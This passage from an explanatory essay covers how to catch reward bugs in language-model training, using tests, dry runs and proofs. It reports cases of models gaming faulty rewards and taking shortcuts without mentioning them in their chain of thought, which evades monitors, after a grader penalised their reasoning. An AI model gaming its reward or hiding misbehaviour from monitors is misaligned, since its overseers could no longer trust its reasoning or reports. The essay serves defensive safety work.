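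The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. The labellers had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving them something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the assembly line can pull to halt production. This would limit the damage once training had started, but only if the labellers saw what the current model was writing. They would have seen it in the experiments where labelling continued during training, but not in those where all the labels came from the original model's text.

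### Scoring known outputs through the whole pipeline

A test before the first update could probably have caught the bug, although Ziegler and colleagues propose only the cord. The programmer runs a few clearly good and clearly bad continuations through the complete pipeline, meaning all the code between the model's text and the number that the learning algorithm receives. If an explicit paragraph scores higher than a cheerful one, something in the pipeline is wrong.

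The researchers already had about 50 suitable comparisons, which they had labelled themselves as examples for the labellers. But two researchers picked the same continuation out of four only about 62% of the time, so even a correct reward would not match all of these choices. A few extreme examples would give a clearer result.

It matters where the programmer reads the score. If the bug was in the code that used the reward model's scores, testing the reward model alone would not have revealed it.

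Even the full test can't check the sign of the penalty. Before the first update, the model in training is identical to the original, so k is 0 for every text and the penalty is 0 whichever sign it has. If the bug had flipped only the penalty's sign, all the known examples would have received the right scores, and training would have rewarded the model for drifting from natural language. To test the penalty, the programmer can feed in made-up probabilities. If the model in training is ten times as likely as the original to write some text, k is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the total should fall by 0.23.

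The preference check that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards also works here: a clearly worse output should never score higher than a better one. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained language models on three deliberately faulty rewards. A single comparison would expose each of them:

| Task | Better output | Its reward | Worse output | Its reward |
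|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Within the limit | 0 | Over the limit | 1 |
| Rate two responses that people like equally | 0.5 for each | 0.6 | 0.9 for the one by Gemini, 0.1 for the one by Claude | 1 |
| Solve a coding problem | Passes every test | 0 | Passes some tests and fails others | 1 |

The word-limit reward is an exact inversion, like the one in 2019. Models trained on it broke the limit every time, while models trained on the correct reward never did. Yet the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), that the models trained on the inverted reward wrote before answering was still mostly about staying within the limit. Across the three tasks, a second model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. A team therefore can't rely on the model's reasoning to reveal a flipped sign during training.

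### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers want to read a model's reasoning because it sometimes reveals misbehaviour, so they generally try to keep graders from scoring it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the reasoning as a private space where the model can think freely without punishment. If a grader penalises the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes there without changing its behaviour.

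Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for a small run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them. Over the course of training:

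- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 on the same tasks at the end, 46 of them silently. The silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model was getting worse, but someone tracking only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

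In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, though it is only one comparison.

A made-up example shows the incentive. An honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and a shortcut earns 1, minus a penalty of 1 if the grader notices it. The grader notices 90% of shortcuts described in the reasoning and 20% of those visible only in the answer.

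| Behaviour | Average reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Average reward if it sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the grader sees the reasoning, a model that takes shortcuts openly would earn more reward by doing the work honestly, and still more by taking shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the reward for leaving shortcuts out, but shortcuts still earn more than honest work. That is a fault in the intended objective, and the designer has to fix it by improving the tests or the penalty.

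### Reasoning exposed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other laboratories have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports incidents in which graders could see the models' reasoning during training. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become less informative, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would do harm, and still aims not to grade it.

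Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and concluded that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incidents would otherwise have caused. According to the review, OpenAI found the incidents with an automatic system that searched its past training runs.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the grading process had access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic. Redwood argues that this exposure significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

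Google's run changed the model's reasoning a great deal, while OpenAI found no clear effect. This may be because Google's penalty targeted shortcuts directly, which strongly pushed the model to stop mentioning them. A grader that sees the reasoning but scores something unrelated would put less pressure on the reasoning.

### Following the text to each grader

OpenAI's system looked for exposed reasoning after the fact, but a programmer could check for it before the first update. The simplest check is to put an invented word into the reasoning of a test episode and search everything the graders receive for that word. If it appears, some grader can read the reasoning.

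The reasoning can also reach a grader indirectly. For example, another model might summarise the whole episode for the grader, and the summary might leave out the invented word but keep the content. A second test covers this case. The programmer keeps the task and the answer the same, replaces the reasoning with a passage that openly plans a shortcut, and confirms that the score doesn't change. In Google's run, the score would presumably have dropped. (A grader that is itself a language model may give slightly different scores each time, so the programmer should repeat the test and compare averages.)

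Testing a few random episodes isn't enough. If the fault affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of missing it, and a sample of 50 has a 1.5% chance. If it affects one episode in 1,000, a sample of 50 will miss it 95% of the time. The fault probably depends on how a particular task or grader is set up, so testing one episode for each combination of task and grader would be more reliable than a larger random sample.

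### A dry run

In a dry run, the model writes outputs and the graders score them as usual, but the learning algorithm doesn't update the model. The program logs each output with every term of its reward and the exact text each grader received. A person then reads the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million continuations, in batches of 1,024. A dry run of one batch would have used about 0.05% as many, and would very likely have shown the bleakest continuations ranked highest. It could also have revealed problems that nobody had thought to test for.

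A language model could help a designer read the log of a dry run. In the study by Yan and Hewitt, a language model looks at outputs with a wide range of rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that raises an untrained model's reward when they add it to the prompt. They then include it in the prompts during training, which makes models more likely to state in their reasoning what they are actually being rewarded for. A designer could use the same method to get a description from the dry run's log, then compare it with the written requirement. A description such as "favours answers that exceed the word limit" would reveal an inverted reward. But Yan and Hewitt drew their outputs from different stages of training, and a dry run contains only outputs from the untrained model. If that model never exceeds the word limit, the log will contain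 no evidence that exceeding it is rewarded.

A dry run also skips the update, so it can't reveal an error there, such as an algorithm that receives the right score and then makes high-scoring text less likely. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments offer a way to test for this. They replaced the labellers with a program that rates how positive a text is, so they knew the true reward exactly, and they used a smaller version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Repeating a short version of this experiment after every code change would show whether the known reward still went up. The test trains only a throwaway model on a substitute objective, so it can be done before the real run.

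### What a proof would have to include

If the code computes −R instead of the reward R, a proof that R is optimality-preserving is still valid, but the best policies under the running reward are the worst ones under R. Google's error was different because it added an input. The intended penalty depended on the task and the answer, while the running one also depended on the reasoning. A proof about the intended penalty doesn't cover how the reasoning affects the score.

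To cover these faults, a proof would have to establish three things about the running code:

1. For every episode, the learning algorithm receives R, or a number that ranks policies in the same way, such as 2R.
2. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning. If S is the score that the code computes, then S(q, c, a) = S(q, c′, a) for every task q, every answer a and any two pieces of reasoning c and c′.
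3. The update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

A proof can cover only part of the objective when the reward comes from a trained model, because no formula defines what that model's scores should be. It can still cover the code that combines the scores with the penalty, which is probably where the sign error was. Mallozzi and colleagues compiled a verified model into the running reward for their racing car. This prevents copying errors in the reward but leaves the code around it unverified.

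The second is easier, even with a language model as the grader, because the proof only has to follow where the text goes. Security researchers call this property non-interference, and use it to show that secret data can't affect public outputs. A programming language with strict data types can enforce a simple version of it. If "reasoning" and "answer" are different types and the grader accepts only answers, code that passes reasoning to the grader won't compile. The program still has to split the model's text in the right place, or some of the reasoning will be labelled as part of the answer.

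The third is the hardest to prove for a large model because each update changes hundreds of millions of numbers or more. Textbook proofs that such updates raise the average reward rely on exact averages and very small steps, and real training has neither. A short training run with a known reward is more practical than a proof.

A proof or a test also applies to only one version of the code. Somebody introduced the 2019 bug while reorganising code that had presumably worked before, so an earlier check would have passed. Software teams usually deal with this by having a program rerun all the tests after every change and block the change if one fails.
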